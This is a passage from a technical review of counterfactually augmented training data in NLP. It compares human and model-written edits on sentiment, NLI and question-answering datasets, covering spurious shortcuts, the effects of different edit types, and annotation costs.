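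Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, provide an independent check. They assume the same kind of data but fit the linear classifiers differently, with Fisher's linear discriminant, and compare each classifier's direction with the robust one's. With the norms used here, their formulas also put the break-even point at 0.5.

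### What moves the threshold

The threshold falls as the shortcut gets stronger. If the spurious features have squared norm s, edits help only when they cover more than 1/(1 + s) of the robust part. The threshold is 20% for a strong shortcut with s = 4 and 80% for a weak one with s = 0.25. Editing is therefore riskier for a classifier that didn't rely much on the shortcut.

The result also depends on how the shortcut changes in the new domain. If the spurious features reversed direction, the classifier trained on ordinary data would fall to 50% accuracy, and one trained on edits covering only a quarter of the robust part would beat it. If their means instead kept more than about 41% of their original size, the ordinary classifier would beat even one trained on complete edits. In the original domain, where the shortcut still works, the ordinary classifier scores 92% and the robust one 84%.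 We would expect a similar loss on ordinary SNLI pairs, where training on edits did reduce accuracy.

Fan and colleagues use their version of the model to explain why edited data seem to help more with sentiment than with natural language inference. They argue that sentiment depends on relatively few features, so an edit changes most of them, while inference depends on many. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with the low agreement between two people editing the same review. If an edit usually changed most of the relevant features, two editors should have changed more of the same words.

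Varying the edits across reviews may matter more than editing each review completely. The linear model assumes that every editor changes the same features, but in practice one editor changes the verdict on the acting and another changes the star rating. Suppose there are many robust features, each with a small effect, and each pair changes a random half of them. Every robust feature then keeps half of its covariance with the label, while the spurious features keep none. Accuracy in the new domain is 83%, compared with 76% when every pair changes the same half. This fits Joshi and He's experiments, in which a wider range of edit types improved accuracy on MultiNLI.

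Ordinary data can also make up for some of what the edits miss. Fan and colleagues show that a suitable blend of the classifier trained on ordinary data and the one trained on edits points closer to the robust classifier than either one alone. When edits cover half of the robust part, the best blend scores 79% in the new domain, while each classifier alone scores 76%. The blend recovers some weight on the unedited robust features but also puts some weight on the spurious ones.

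### Edits that change the wrong thing

Editors may also change spurious features by mistake. In the linear model, an editor who reverses the spurious features along with the robust ones leaves the shortcut as strong as before. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) analyses such errors for programs that choose which sentences to edit. Its example is a beer review: "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." The label is about smell, so the sentence about taste is spurious.

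A program that edits the wrong sentence might write "It tastes terrible". The taste then reverses with the label while the smell stays the same, which is the opposite of what the edit should do. If a fifth of the edits contain this error and the rest are perfect, smell keeps 80% of its association with the label and taste keeps 20%. If the program instead replaces the taste sentence with "It smells terrible", the review contradicts itself, but the error does half as much damage, so smell keeps 90% and taste keeps 10%.

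Plyler and Chi propose repeating the automatic editing, using each round of edits to train a better program for choosing sentences. In their simplified model, this removes the shortcut only if the initial error rate is below a threshold. Above it, each round makes more errors than the last and strengthens the shortcut, until the program relies on the spurious signal and the intended signal is no longer associated with the label.

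### Words do not have fixed weights

All these models assume that features come in separate groups and that each feature pushes the label in a fixed direction. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative for this reason, and Fan and colleagues list the assumption that features are independent as a limitation. Real text doesn't have separable features. Joshi and He treat robust features in language as hidden properties, such as quantity or sentiment, that an editor can change only by changing words.

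A word like "not" doesn't fit into either group. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) calls a feature necessary if changing it would probably change the label, and sufficient if adding it would probably produce the label. The film title "Titanic" is usually neither, so a sentiment classifier should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary but not sufficient, because its effect depends on the words around it. A model will make mistakes if it ignores "not" or always treats it as a sign of contradiction.

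No set of additive weights can correctly classify the sentiment of all four phrases "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". Half of the phrases with "not" are positive, as are half of those with "good", so neither word predicts the label by itself. A linear fit gives both words a weight of zero, even though together they determine the label. A neural network such as BERT can learn the combination, which limits how far the linear model's accuracy figures apply to such networks.

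*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill et al., 2021) goes further and argues that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" should not count as evidence of a positive review until the reader has checked for negation and sarcasm. On this view, the linear model's robust features are also shortcuts. That seems too strict if the goal is only a classifier that works on Yelp, since "amazing" will usually mean praise there too, but it is a reasonable standard for testing whether a model understands language.

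Gardner and colleagues also derived a rule for editing. Under strong independence assumptions, the practical way to remove correlations between single words and labels in the edited texts is to flip the label in half of the edits that touch each word. They compared this rule with two sets of expert edits. In the IMDb reviews, every edit flipped the label, and words correlated with labels about as much in the edited reviews as in the originals. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about paragraphs, edits flipped the label 43% of the time for the median word, and most of the correlations disappeared.

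In the linear model, training on originals and edits together cancels the correlations from unchanged words, but not those from words that editors insert repeatedly, such as "great". Gardner and colleagues concede that human editing cannot meet their independence assumptions, and they offer the result as a guideline to flip the label in roughly half of the edits and check the edited data for new correlations.

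## Results on new domains when the amount of data is held equal

The edited SNLI training set is five times as large as its seed set, so a classifier trained on it may beat one trained on the seeds simply because it has more data. The size-matched baseline is 8,330 ordinary pairs.

Besides ruling out that explanation, this baseline matches the choice most dataset builders face, which is whether to spend their time on edits or on new examples. A comparison with the seeds alone is useful in practice only when new examples are unavailable, such as when a disease is so rare that few scans of it exist.

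The edited set has less variety than a random sample of the same size. It contains 1,666 seed pairs in five versions each, while 8,330 random SNLI pairs cover far more scenes. The comparison is still fair to the edits, because reworking existing examples reduces variety and the comparison should count that loss.

### Edited SNLI pairs tested on MultiNLI

Huang and colleagues made this comparison for natural language inference. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the 8,300 seeds and edits, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or the 1,700 seeds alone. They drew the ordinary sample five times so that the result would not depend on a single draw. For each round of training, they did 20 runs with randomly chosen learning rates, batch sizes and random seeds. They then tested every classifier on the 20,000 validation pairs of MultiNLI.

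The median classifier trained on seeds and edits did better than the median classifier trained on seeds alone, but no better than the one trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. Huang and colleagues link the gain over seeds alone to the new wording in the edits. The two larger training sets also gave similar results on most types of purpose-built challenge examples, such as antonyms and numerical reasoning, though the edited set did worse on negation.

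Joshi and He repeated the comparison at several sizes, always giving the baseline as many SNLI pairs as the edited set contained. The edited set gave higher accuracy on MultiNLI only below about 2,000 examples. Above that, the ordinary pairs gave higher accuracy. Joshi and He attribute this to editors making the same few kinds of change, while new ordinary pairs keep adding new robust features.

The number of edits per seed may also matter. In a related experiment with 1,400 examples, where the edited set beat the baseline, Joshi and He used 700 seeds with one edit each. The full set has four edits per seed, so edited examples made up half of the small training set but four fifths of the full one. Neither study separates the effect of this difference from the effect of size.

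Joshi and He also compared two pretrained models, averaging over five runs. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI after training on the edited set and 59.7% after training on ordinary pairs, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. RoBERTa did clearly worse with the edited set, scoring 70.0% compared with 73.8% with ordinary pairs. They argue that a better pretrained model can already learn rare robust features from ordinary pairs, so edits help it less.

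That would explain a gain shrinking to zero, but not a loss of nearly 4 points. The linear model can explain the loss, because incomplete edits are riskier for a classifier that relied little on the shortcut.

In question answering, a classifier trained on about 1,000 edited examples roughly matched the baseline on a new domain, but its score fell as the edited set grew. Joshi and He trained it on BoolQ questions with edits collected by Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, and tested it on questions from MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset. They measured F1, which penalises both missed positives and false ones, because the test answers were unbalanced. They suspect the classifier overfitted to the few types of edit in the data.

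### Edited film reviews tested on other sources

The sentiment results looked much better. In 2021, Kaushik and colleagues again compared training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 3,400 texts that included both originals and edits, but used test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. The 2020 test sets had been unbalanced, so a classifier could gain accuracy by predicting the more common label more often. Each cell gives two accuracies in percent, the first after training on originals only and the second after training on originals and edits.

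| Test set | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74.5 → 79.3 | 74.3 → 78.6 | 68.9 → 71.4 | 80.0 → 83.3 |
| Twitter | 63.1 → 66.8 | 63.7 → 72.4 | 50.7 → 58.2 | 72.6 → 82.8 |
| Yelp | 81.9 → 85.6 | 82.3 → 86.3 | 72.0 → 73.7 | 84.3 → 86.6 |

Accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, but some of the biggest gains from 2020 shrank. Naive Bayes gained 4.3 points on Amazon and 4.0 on Yelp, down from 15.7 and 12.1. The Naive Bayes baseline did better on the balanced tests, which suggests that part of the earlier gain came from correcting a bias towards one label.

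BERT's gain on Twitter grew instead, from 3.6 points to 10.2. Its accuracy after training on edits was almost the same in both studies (82.9% and 82.8%), but the baseline fell from 79.3% to 72.6%. Kaushik and colleagues give no measure of variation for these figures, so the low baseline could be partly due to chance.

They also tested whether label-flipping copies helped as much when programs wrote them instead of human editors. Four automatic style-transfer programs rewrote the original reviews to express the opposite sentiment. Human edits gave higher accuracy in all 48 comparisons (four programs, four classifiers and three test sets). The automatic copies gave higher accuracy than the same number of ordinary reviews in only 8 of the 48, although Kaushik and colleagues describe the copies as often better. This is good evidence that the human edits contributed more than flipped labels. The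 four programs dated from 2020 or earlier, so the results do not show how better programs would have done.

### A retest of both tasks

*PairCFR* is a better test of whether the two tasks differ, because it covers both with the same pretrained models. Its figures average ten runs for sentiment and seven for natural language inference, and its baseline has as many ordinary examples as the edited set. The table compares ordinary data with edited data under standard training and omits the training method that the paper proposes. Sentence-BERT is a BERT-like model tuned to compare texts. SST-2 contains short excerpts from film reviews, and the MultiNLI figures are the mean of its two validation halves.

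| Test set | Sentence-BERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.7 → 83.9 | 86.4 → 86.4 | 87.1 → 88.5 |
| Twitter | 84.0 → 85.9 | 81.7 → 83.3 | 81.4 → 83.4 |
| Yelp | 89.7 → 87.9 | 91.0 → 89.9 | 94.0 → 92.2 |
| SST-2 | 82.0 → 82.8 | 82.6 → 85.7 | 86.0 → 86.5 |
| MultiNLI | 54.9 → 57.3 | 58.4 → 59.7 | 70.8 → 70.6 |

BERT's sentiment gains are much smaller here than in 2021, mainly because the baseline is stronger. On Yelp, BERT scored 91.0% with ordinary reviews alone, compared with 84.3% in 2021, and 89.9% with edits, compared with 86.6%. *PairCFR* tuned the learning rate by hand and trained for up to 20 epochs (passes through the data), which may have helped the baseline more than the edited set. The test sets may also differ. Still, the edits' advantage in 2021 probably came partly from a poorly trained baseline, so matching the number of examples is not enough to make the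 comparison fair.

On Yelp, all three models scored 1.1 to 1.9 points lower with edits. *PairCFR* attributes this to Yelp's similarity to the film reviews, and the baselines support that explanation. Every model trained on ordinary film reviews scored higher on Yelp than on the IMDb test set, so Yelp was not a difficult new domain. On Twitter, where the BERT baseline scored 8.5 points lower than on IMDb, the edits added 1.6 points.

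Edits also reduced accuracy in the original domain, as the linear model predicts. The three models lost 1.5 to 2.6 points on IMDb and 4.3 to 5.4 on SNLI.

### Why the results differ

The task makes less difference than the early studies suggested. In *PairCFR*, BERT gained an average of 0.9 points on the four sentiment tests and 1.3 on MultiNLI. Its errors fell by about 6% on sentiment and 3% on MultiNLI, so sentiment improved more by that measure. This gives some support to Fan and colleagues' idea that sentiment depends on fewer features, but the difference is small.

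Differences in pretraining fit the pattern better. The gain on MultiNLI falls as the models' baseline accuracy rises, from 2.4 points for Sentence-BERT to 1.3 for BERT and −0.2 for RoBERTa. The average sentiment gain also falls, from about 1 point to 0.5. Joshi and He found a larger loss for RoBERTa on MultiNLI, mostly because their baseline was higher. Their RoBERTa scored about the same with edits as the one in *PairCFR* (70.0% and 70.6%), but it scored 73.8% with ordinary data, compared with 70.8% in *PairCFR*. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but all three teams that tested RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI found no gain.

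One result in *PairCFR* seems to contradict this, but the test data may not have been a new domain for the model. T5-base, a text model that Google released in 2019, scored 70.2% and 71.6% on the two halves of MultiNLI after training on the 8,300 seeds and edits. It did no better with more than twice as many ordinary pairs, scoring 69.5% and 71.6% after training on 20,000. However, Google had included MultiNLI in the training mixture for its released T5 models.

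MultiNLI may also be too similar to SNLI for a classifier to benefit from dropping shortcuts. Its premises differ, but crowd workers wrote its hypotheses in much the same way. If they shared the habits of SNLI's writers, such as using "never" in contradictions, the shortcut would still work. In the linear model, a classifier trained on ordinary data can then outperform one trained on even complete edits.

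Results from Chen and colleagues make this explanation less convincing. They trained RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) on 100,000 SNLI pairs, with and without the 8,300 human-edited examples and their seeds. They then tested on MNLI-hard, the part of MultiNLI that a classifier cannot solve from the hypothesis alone. Adding the edited examples and their seeds raised accuracy from 78.0% to 79.0% on one half of MNLI-hard and left it nearly unchanged on the other (79.1% to 79.0%). On QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 72.8%.

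The human-edited data made up only about 8% of the larger set, so we should not expect a large effect from them. But adding them was enough to raise accuracy on one set of logical inferences from 85.5% to 90.7%. What the classifier learned from the edits did not carry over to MNLI-hard or QNLI.

Chen and colleagues' own edited data did better. They had GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, write the edits, and built a training set of 75,000 examples:

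| Training data | MNLI-hard, first half | MNLI-hard, second half | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 SNLI pairs | 78.0 | 79.1 | 73.4 |
| All 549,000 SNLI pairs | 78.5 | 78.2 | 64.5 |
| 75,000 examples built with GPT-3 edits | 79.2 | 79.5 | 79.1 |

This is the best result for edits in natural language inference, since the edited set beat larger ordinary sets. However, the sets differ in more than the edits. Chen and colleagues chose seeds that an existing method had marked as ambiguous, because earlier work suggested that such examples make classifiers more robust. They also used DeBERTa-v2, a strong classifier, to filter out edits that had not changed the label as intended, so the new training data reflected some of what that classifier had learned. A fairer baseline would use the same number of ambiguous SNLI pairs without edits.

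The QNLI gain is particularly hard to interpret. Increasing the ordinary data from 100,000 pairs to 549,000 lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, so training on SNLI pairs seems to make a classifier worse at QNLI. Some of the edited set's advantage may come from containing fewer SNLI pairs.

### Newer models

No published study appears to fine-tune a current large language model on edited text and, separately, on the same amount of ordinary text, then test both versions on a new domain. *COFFEQA* (2026), a paper on question answering, says that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models has received limited attention.

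Several 2026 studies still compare a classifier trained on originals alone with one trained on originals plus edits. In both *iFlip* (2026) and *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), the second classifier gets about twice as much data. Even with the extra data, edits do not always help. *Macro* (2026) tests Gemma 3 12B, a Google model about 100 times the size of BERT, on two multilingual classification datasets. Edits from one of the methods it compares lowered accuracy on ordinary test examples by 0.8% and 2.2%.

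The larger gains are still on edited tests. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers judging the sentiment towards one aspect of a product or service. The best edits raised accuracy from 62.8% to 74.6% on edited test pairs, but only from 87.2% to 88.4% on the standard test.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) used GPT-5-mini to edit the premises of 14,631 SNLI pairs whose hypotheses contained phrases strongly linked to one label, such as "nobody is". Román Jaimes then took ELECTRA-Small, a 2020 model that had already been trained on SNLI, and trained it further on a mixture of edited and ordinary pairs. The share of test pairs for which it classified both the original and the edited version correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while its accuracy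 on ordinary SNLI fell about 1 point to 88.4%. The same procedure produced the edits for training and testing, so the model may have improved partly by learning GPT-5-mini's way of editing.

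## Narrow edits and the new shortcuts they create

In the linear model, a classifier trained on incomplete edits ignores both the spurious features and the robust features that editors did not change. Fan and colleagues call this myopia. To test whether it happens with real text, Joshi and He sorted the edited SNLI pairs by how the editor had changed the wording, then trained classifiers on one kind of edit and tested them on the others.

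### Six types of edit

A program cannot pick out robust features directly, so Joshi and He used grammatical rules to sort the edits into six perturbation types:

| Perturbation type | What the editor does | Example | Texts in the NLI training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase replacement | swaps a short phrase and keeps the rest of the sentence structure | "saw" becomes "had just met" | 2,760 |
| Word replacement | swaps a few words for others of the same part of speech | "swimming" becomes "running" | 1,568 |
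| Insertion | only adds words or short phrases | "the man" becomes "the tall man" | 1,462 |
| Deletion | only removes words or short phrases | "the lazy person" becomes "the person" | 562 |
| Quantifier | changes a number word | "many children" becomes "three children" | 344 |
| Negation | adds or removes a negation | "is fetching" becomes "is not fetching" | 200 |

The counts include the seed of each edit, so there are 1,380 phrase replacements and only 100 negations. The six types total 3,448 edits, about half of the 6,664 in the training set, so the rules do not cover every edit. The first three types make up 84% of the 3,448.

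These six types describe the wording of an edit more than its meaning. Changing "swimming" to "running" and "man" to "woman" are both word replacements, although they affect different robust features. A classifier could therefore do well on all six types and still miss features that no editor changed.

### Training on one type and testing on the others

Only the three largest types had enough edits for training. For each, Joshi and He fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 seeds and their 700 edits. The baseline used 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Each type has its own test set, which also contains both seeds and edits. The figures below are percent accuracies averaged over five runs with different random seeds.

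| Training data | Word replacement | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Models trained on insertions reached 79.3% accuracy on insertions but 67.8% on word replacements, compared with 75.2% on word replacements for models trained on ordinary pairs. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on word replacements and lowered it on insertions. Training on insertions also improved accuracy on deletions, which makes sense because an insertion read backwards is a deletion.

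A classifier trained on phrase replacements transferred better. It was more accurate on word replacements, insertions and deletions than one trained on ordinary pairs. Joshi and He suggest this is because phrase replacements are broad enough to include changes of the other types. But the same classifier scored 1.5 points below the baseline on phrase replacements themselves and about 3 points below it on quantifiers and negations.

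The largest loss in the table, 14 points on negation after training on insertions, was measured on only 80 test examples, so a few of those points could easily be due to chance.

The baseline's original accuracy also reflected a lucky sample of training data. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples in an appendix, the baseline's average accuracy was lower on all six types, falling for example from 74.9% to 71.4% on insertions. Compared with this average, training on word replacements or phrase replacements improved accuracy on every type, including those missing from the training data. Some of that improvement may come from familiarity with edited text, which makes up half of each test set.

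In the repeated experiment, training on insertions still made the classifier worse at other types of edit. It scored 71.1% on word replacements, compared with 75.1% after training on ordinary pairs, and 57.8% on negations, compared with 66.8%. Joshi and He say that most of their original trends held up. Each type of training edit still gave the best results on its own type, but the stronger claim, that training on one type makes a classifier worse at others, is well supported only for insertions.

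Even that harm disappeared when edits made up a small part of a larger training set. With 7,000 examples, 10% of them insertion edits, accuracy on word replacements was 80.4%, compared with 79.9% for ordinary pairs alone. Accuracy on negations was the same with both training sets. The ordinary pairs presumably kept the classifier using the features that the insertions left unchanged.

Transfer was also better in question answering, where Joshi and He added 683 edits of one type to a BoolQ training set of 9,427 examples. Adding word replacements raised accuracy on phrase replacements from 69.0% to 80.8%. Adding negations helped most on other negations and lowered accuracy on word and phrase replacements by 2 to 3 points.

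### Variety in a set of fixed size

Joshi and He next tested whether mixing edit types improves accuracy on MultiNLI. They started with 1,400 training examples in which every edit was an insertion, then added one edit type at a time while keeping the total at 1,400. Accuracy rose as the number of types increased.

They conclude that variety matters even when each type contributes only a few examples. Starting from insertions weakens this conclusion, because insertions had transferred worst of the three types tested, so replacing some of them with almost anything else might have raised accuracy. Starting from phrase replacements would have been a stricter test.

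Huang and colleagues measured narrowness more simply, by counting distinct word sequences. The 8,300 seeds and edits contain 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. Since the seeds alone contain 21,500, the 6,664 edits added about 21,000, or roughly three each. The same number of new ordinary pairs would have added about 39,000, or nearly six each.

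An edit therefore adds a little over half as much new wording as a new example does. The count is less informative about robust features, because changing one word in the middle of a sentence can create four new sequences regardless of the word's meaning.

### Negation and word overlap

Narrow edits can also strengthen a shortcut they were meant to weaken. In an SNLI example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." An editor has even more reason to use "not", because adding it is often the smallest change that produces a contradiction. If all editors did this, a classifier could recognise contradictions from the negation alone.

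Joshi and He found that most seed hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" were labelled as contradictions, and that the share rose when the edits were included. The increase must come from the edited hypotheses. Editing the premise instead leaves the "not" in place and pairs the hypothesis with the two other labels, which weakens the link between negation and contradiction. Even 100 negation edits could outweigh this effect if few of the 1,666 seed hypotheses contained a negation.

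This is compatible with Kaushik and colleagues' finding that the edits made hypotheses much less useful on their own. The edits strengthened one cue in the hypothesis but made the label harder to predict from the hypothesis as a whole.

Joshi and He measured the harm with two tests. The first, a stress test, adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every MultiNLI hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. The second uses MultiNLI pairs that are not contradictions but whose hypotheses already contain a negation.

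| Training data | Stress test | MultiNLI pairs with negation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 57.5 | 63.3 |
| Seeds and edits | 49.6 | 55.7 |

Both gaps are nearly twice the standard deviation between runs. The second is more relevant in practice, because nobody naturally ends a sentence with "and false is not true". However, that test includes only cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so a classifier that predicted contradiction more often for any reason would also do worse on it.

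Huang and colleagues found the loss on negation using the same stress test. Their median classifier trained on seeds and edits was less accurate there than even the one trained on the seeds alone, which had less training data.

Word overlap shows a similar pattern. In pairs where more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, entailment is more common in the edited data than in the seed data, probably because reusing the premise's words is an easy way to write a hypothesis that follows from it.

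In this case there is no evidence that the edits did harm. Joshi and He used HANS, a challenge set that includes pairs with high overlap but no entailment, such as "The boy chased the dog" and "The dog chased the boy". Classifiers trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on these pairs, so the test was too hard to show whether the edits had made the classifiers worse.

Román Jaimes used GPT-5-mini to edit only the premise, which is one way to avoid new cues in the hypothesis. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the SNLI training data, always in contradictions. Pairing each of these contradictions with an edited premise that makes the same hypothesis true reduces the share of contradictions among examples with the phrase from 100% to 50%.

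The phrase "nobody is" keeps some predictive power after this procedure, although Román Jaimes describes that power as removed. The procedure turns contradictions only into entailments, so the phrase never appears in a neutral pair and still narrows the three possible labels to two. The share of neutral pairs also drops to a sixth when the seeds and edits are combined. The edited premises may contain new cues, which Román Jaimes's check could not detect because it used a hypothesis-only classifier.

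### Looser edits

If small edits are too narrow, larger ones might help. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, tried larger edits on sentences from IMDb reviews. Their program first picks out words and phrases that name things, such as "movie" or "plot devices", by matching them to a database of everyday concepts. It then writes a new sentence with the opposite sentiment, using a version of the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on either positive or negative text. A search procedure steers the model towards sentences that contain the chosen words.

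The program's looser setting keeps only the first word of the original as a starting point, while its tighter setting keeps the longest opening that a sentiment classifier rates as neutral. Given "The motorcycle is the worst part in the game", the looser setting produced "The best part of the game is the motorcycle chase sequence." The tighter one produced "The motorcycle is the best part of the film, and it's a game changer." Both keep the required words and reverse the sentiment, but the second is about a film instead of a game.

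Howard and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on 8,173 sentences. In the edited conditions, 2,203 of these were edited copies. The table shows average accuracy over 30 runs and two measures of the edits. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn the original into the edited copy. The variety score is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, so a higher score means less repetition.

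| Source of edits | Edit distance | Variety score | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | – | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Human editors | 20 | 0.49 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |
| Tighter setting | 48 | 0.45 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Looser setting | 89 | 0.38 | 78.9 | 94.9 | 91.8 |

Both settings improved slightly on ordinary sentences in all three new domains. They matched the human edits on Amazon, did slightly better on Yelp, and did clearly worse on Twitter. They also did better than two earlier programs that made small edits by replacing or deleting words.

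The looser setting changed over four times as much text as the human editors did, but its variety scores were lower, so larger edits are not necessarily more varied. Such scores usually fall as a set grows, but the human-edited set was the largest, so size does not explain the difference. GPT-2 also seems to have had stock phrases, since two of its positive sentences that Howard and colleagues print end with "in a long time".

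Changing more of the text also tended to lower accuracy. Howard and colleagues generated several candidates for each original and compared the most similar ones with the least similar. The more similar edits gave higher accuracy on Amazon (92.0% vs. 91.5%) and Twitter (77.7% vs. 77.0%), and about the same on Yelp. When the program no longer had to include words from the original, it wrote new reviews rather than edits, and accuracy fell on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews.

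Howard and colleagues conclude that the best edits lie somewhere between minimal changes and free rewriting. This is plausible, but label errors make that point hard to locate. When Howard and colleagues checked 50 edits from each setting, only 46% of the tighter edits and 40% of the looser ones were acceptable sentences with the intended sentiment. The two earlier programs scored 24% and 28%, so the advantage over them may come from fewer errors as well as larger edits. More than half of the new texts failed this check, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement over ordinary data came from reversing the sentiment.

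Adding more edits of the same kind did not solve the problem. When Howard and colleagues increased the number of tighter edits from 4,732 to 7,489, accuracy kept rising on a contrast set of IMDb test reviews with small expert edits, but levelled off on Amazon.

### Variety in edits by newer models

*SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared sets of edited film reviews by counting the "corpora", presumably meaning words, that were absent from the originals. Human edits added 1,392, while edits by an OpenAI model added 1,490. CORE, an earlier method that combines GPT-3 with a retrieval system, added only 498. Yet training on CORE's edits gave the highest average accuracy on four out-of-distribution tests, at 89.9%, compared with 89.6% for the OpenAI model's edits and 88.9% for the human edits. These differences are small, but they give no sign that adding more new words improves transfer.

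One of their examples suggests why. The original review begins "Long, boring, blasphemous", and its writer was glad to see the "ending credits". The human editor kept "long" and "ending". The OpenAI model changed them to "short" and "beginning", replacing words with their opposites even where those words had little to do with the verdict. These changes add vocabulary but also alter the context that the edit should preserve.

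Like people, language models often edit a sentence by adding "not". *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* tested three models in six languages, and its error analysis found that they often inserted a negation and changed little else. In many cases the label did not change or the result was ambiguous. The models also tended to edit similar words in English, German and Spanish, so collecting edits in several European languages may add less variety than it seems to.

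Measures based on wording can miss this kind of repetition. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) examines a related task, in which one model rewrites prompts to make another model invent facts. Within each group of successful rewrites, the average edit distance between two texts was 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 presumably means nothing in common, so the rewrites were extremely varied by this measure. But when the rewriting model, Mistral-7B, rewrote 100 new examples twice each, it shortened the context in 83.5% of the rewrites and removed instructions to check the facts in 79.5%. Both changes must have occurred in at least 63% of the rewrites.

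## What an edited text example costs, from people and from language models

An edit that improves a classifier less than a new example would can still be worth buying if it costs much less. In pilot runs, Kaushik and colleagues found that workers took about 5 minutes to edit a film review and about 4 minutes to edit a sentence in an NLI pair. They paid 65 cents for each edit and another 15 cents for each check. At those speeds, editors earned $7.80 an hour on reviews and $9.75 on sentences, when the US federal minimum wage was $7.25.

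The workers' pay totaled $10,778. The final datasets contain 11,504 edits, so each edit cost about 94 cents. This is more than 65 cents partly because Kaushik and colleagues paid for two edits of every review and kept only one.

Checking seems to have taken a small share of the money. At 65 cents each, 5,000 review edits and 10,000 NLI edits would have cost $9,750. That leaves about $1,000 for checks, or 10 cents for each edited NLI pair. Three people checked each pair. At 15 cents a check, that would have cost 45 cents per pair, so one payment probably covered several pairs. The total excludes the weeks the researchers spent checking.

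### Whether editing is quicker than writing

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, expected editing to save time and found that it did not. Their annotators read a premise from Wikipedia and wrote three hypotheses, one for each NLI label. In the standard version, they typed into empty boxes. In one editing version, each box started with a copy of the premise, and in another it started with a similar sentence.

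Annotators took 3 to 4 minutes per premise in every version. Many of them worked on several versions and did the standard one first, so they had more practice by the time they edited, but they were no faster. Annotators probably spend most of the time reading the premise and thinking of something that is true, possible or false, which they also have to do when editing.

Bowman and colleagues' annotators wrote new sentences, while Kaushik and colleagues' workers edited labelled examples. Changing "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses" might be quicker than turning a premise into a hypothesis, but the recorded times don't show this. Kaushik and colleagues' workers needed 4 minutes to edit one sentence, and Bowman and colleagues' annotators wrote three new ones in about the same time. The two times are only loosely comparable, because Bowman and colleagues' annotators were professionals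 and did not have to keep their changes small.

The editing versions did produce cleaner data. Starting from a copy of the premise largely removed the link between negation and contradiction, which the edits to SNLI had strengthened. But when Bowman and colleagues trained the models further on eight other language tasks, the models first trained on the standard examples still did best.

### What a fixed budget buys

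Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, treated the price of an edit as a variable. Their cost ratio, r, is the cost of editing a question divided by the cost of writing a new one. They call an original question and its edits a cluster. If a new question costs 1 unit, a cluster of c questions costs 1 for the original and r for each of the c − 1 edits. A budget b therefore buys C clusters, where

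b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C

With a budget of 1,500 and four questions in each cluster, the formula gives:

| Cost ratio | Cost of a cluster | Clusters | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1,154 | 4,615 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 1 | 4 | 375 | 1,500 |

Without editing, the same budget buys 1,500 new questions. If an edit costs a third as much as a new question, editing raises the total to 3,000 but reduces the number of originals to 750.

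Khashabi and colleagues tested this on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about paragraphs. Workers reversed the answer to a question by adding or removing up to four words. For example, "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" became "Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons?" The researchers encouraged workers to keep editing until a RoBERTa classifier was unsure of the answer. Other workers then answered every edited question, and the researchers dropped any without an agreed answer. This process expanded about 4,000 original questions into a set of 17,000.

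The researchers then trained RoBERTa-large on the samples that a budget of 1,500 would buy, drawing each sample five times. They tested on 339 expert-edited BoolQ questions, 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, and the ordinary BoolQ test set. Clusters of four worked better than new questions when the cost ratio was 0.6 or lower, and roughly as well when it was 1.

The size of the gain is less clear. The abstract reports 9% on the expert edits and 4.5% on MultiRC for ratios under 0.6, but the caption to the plot of these results reports 3% to 5% at 0.6.

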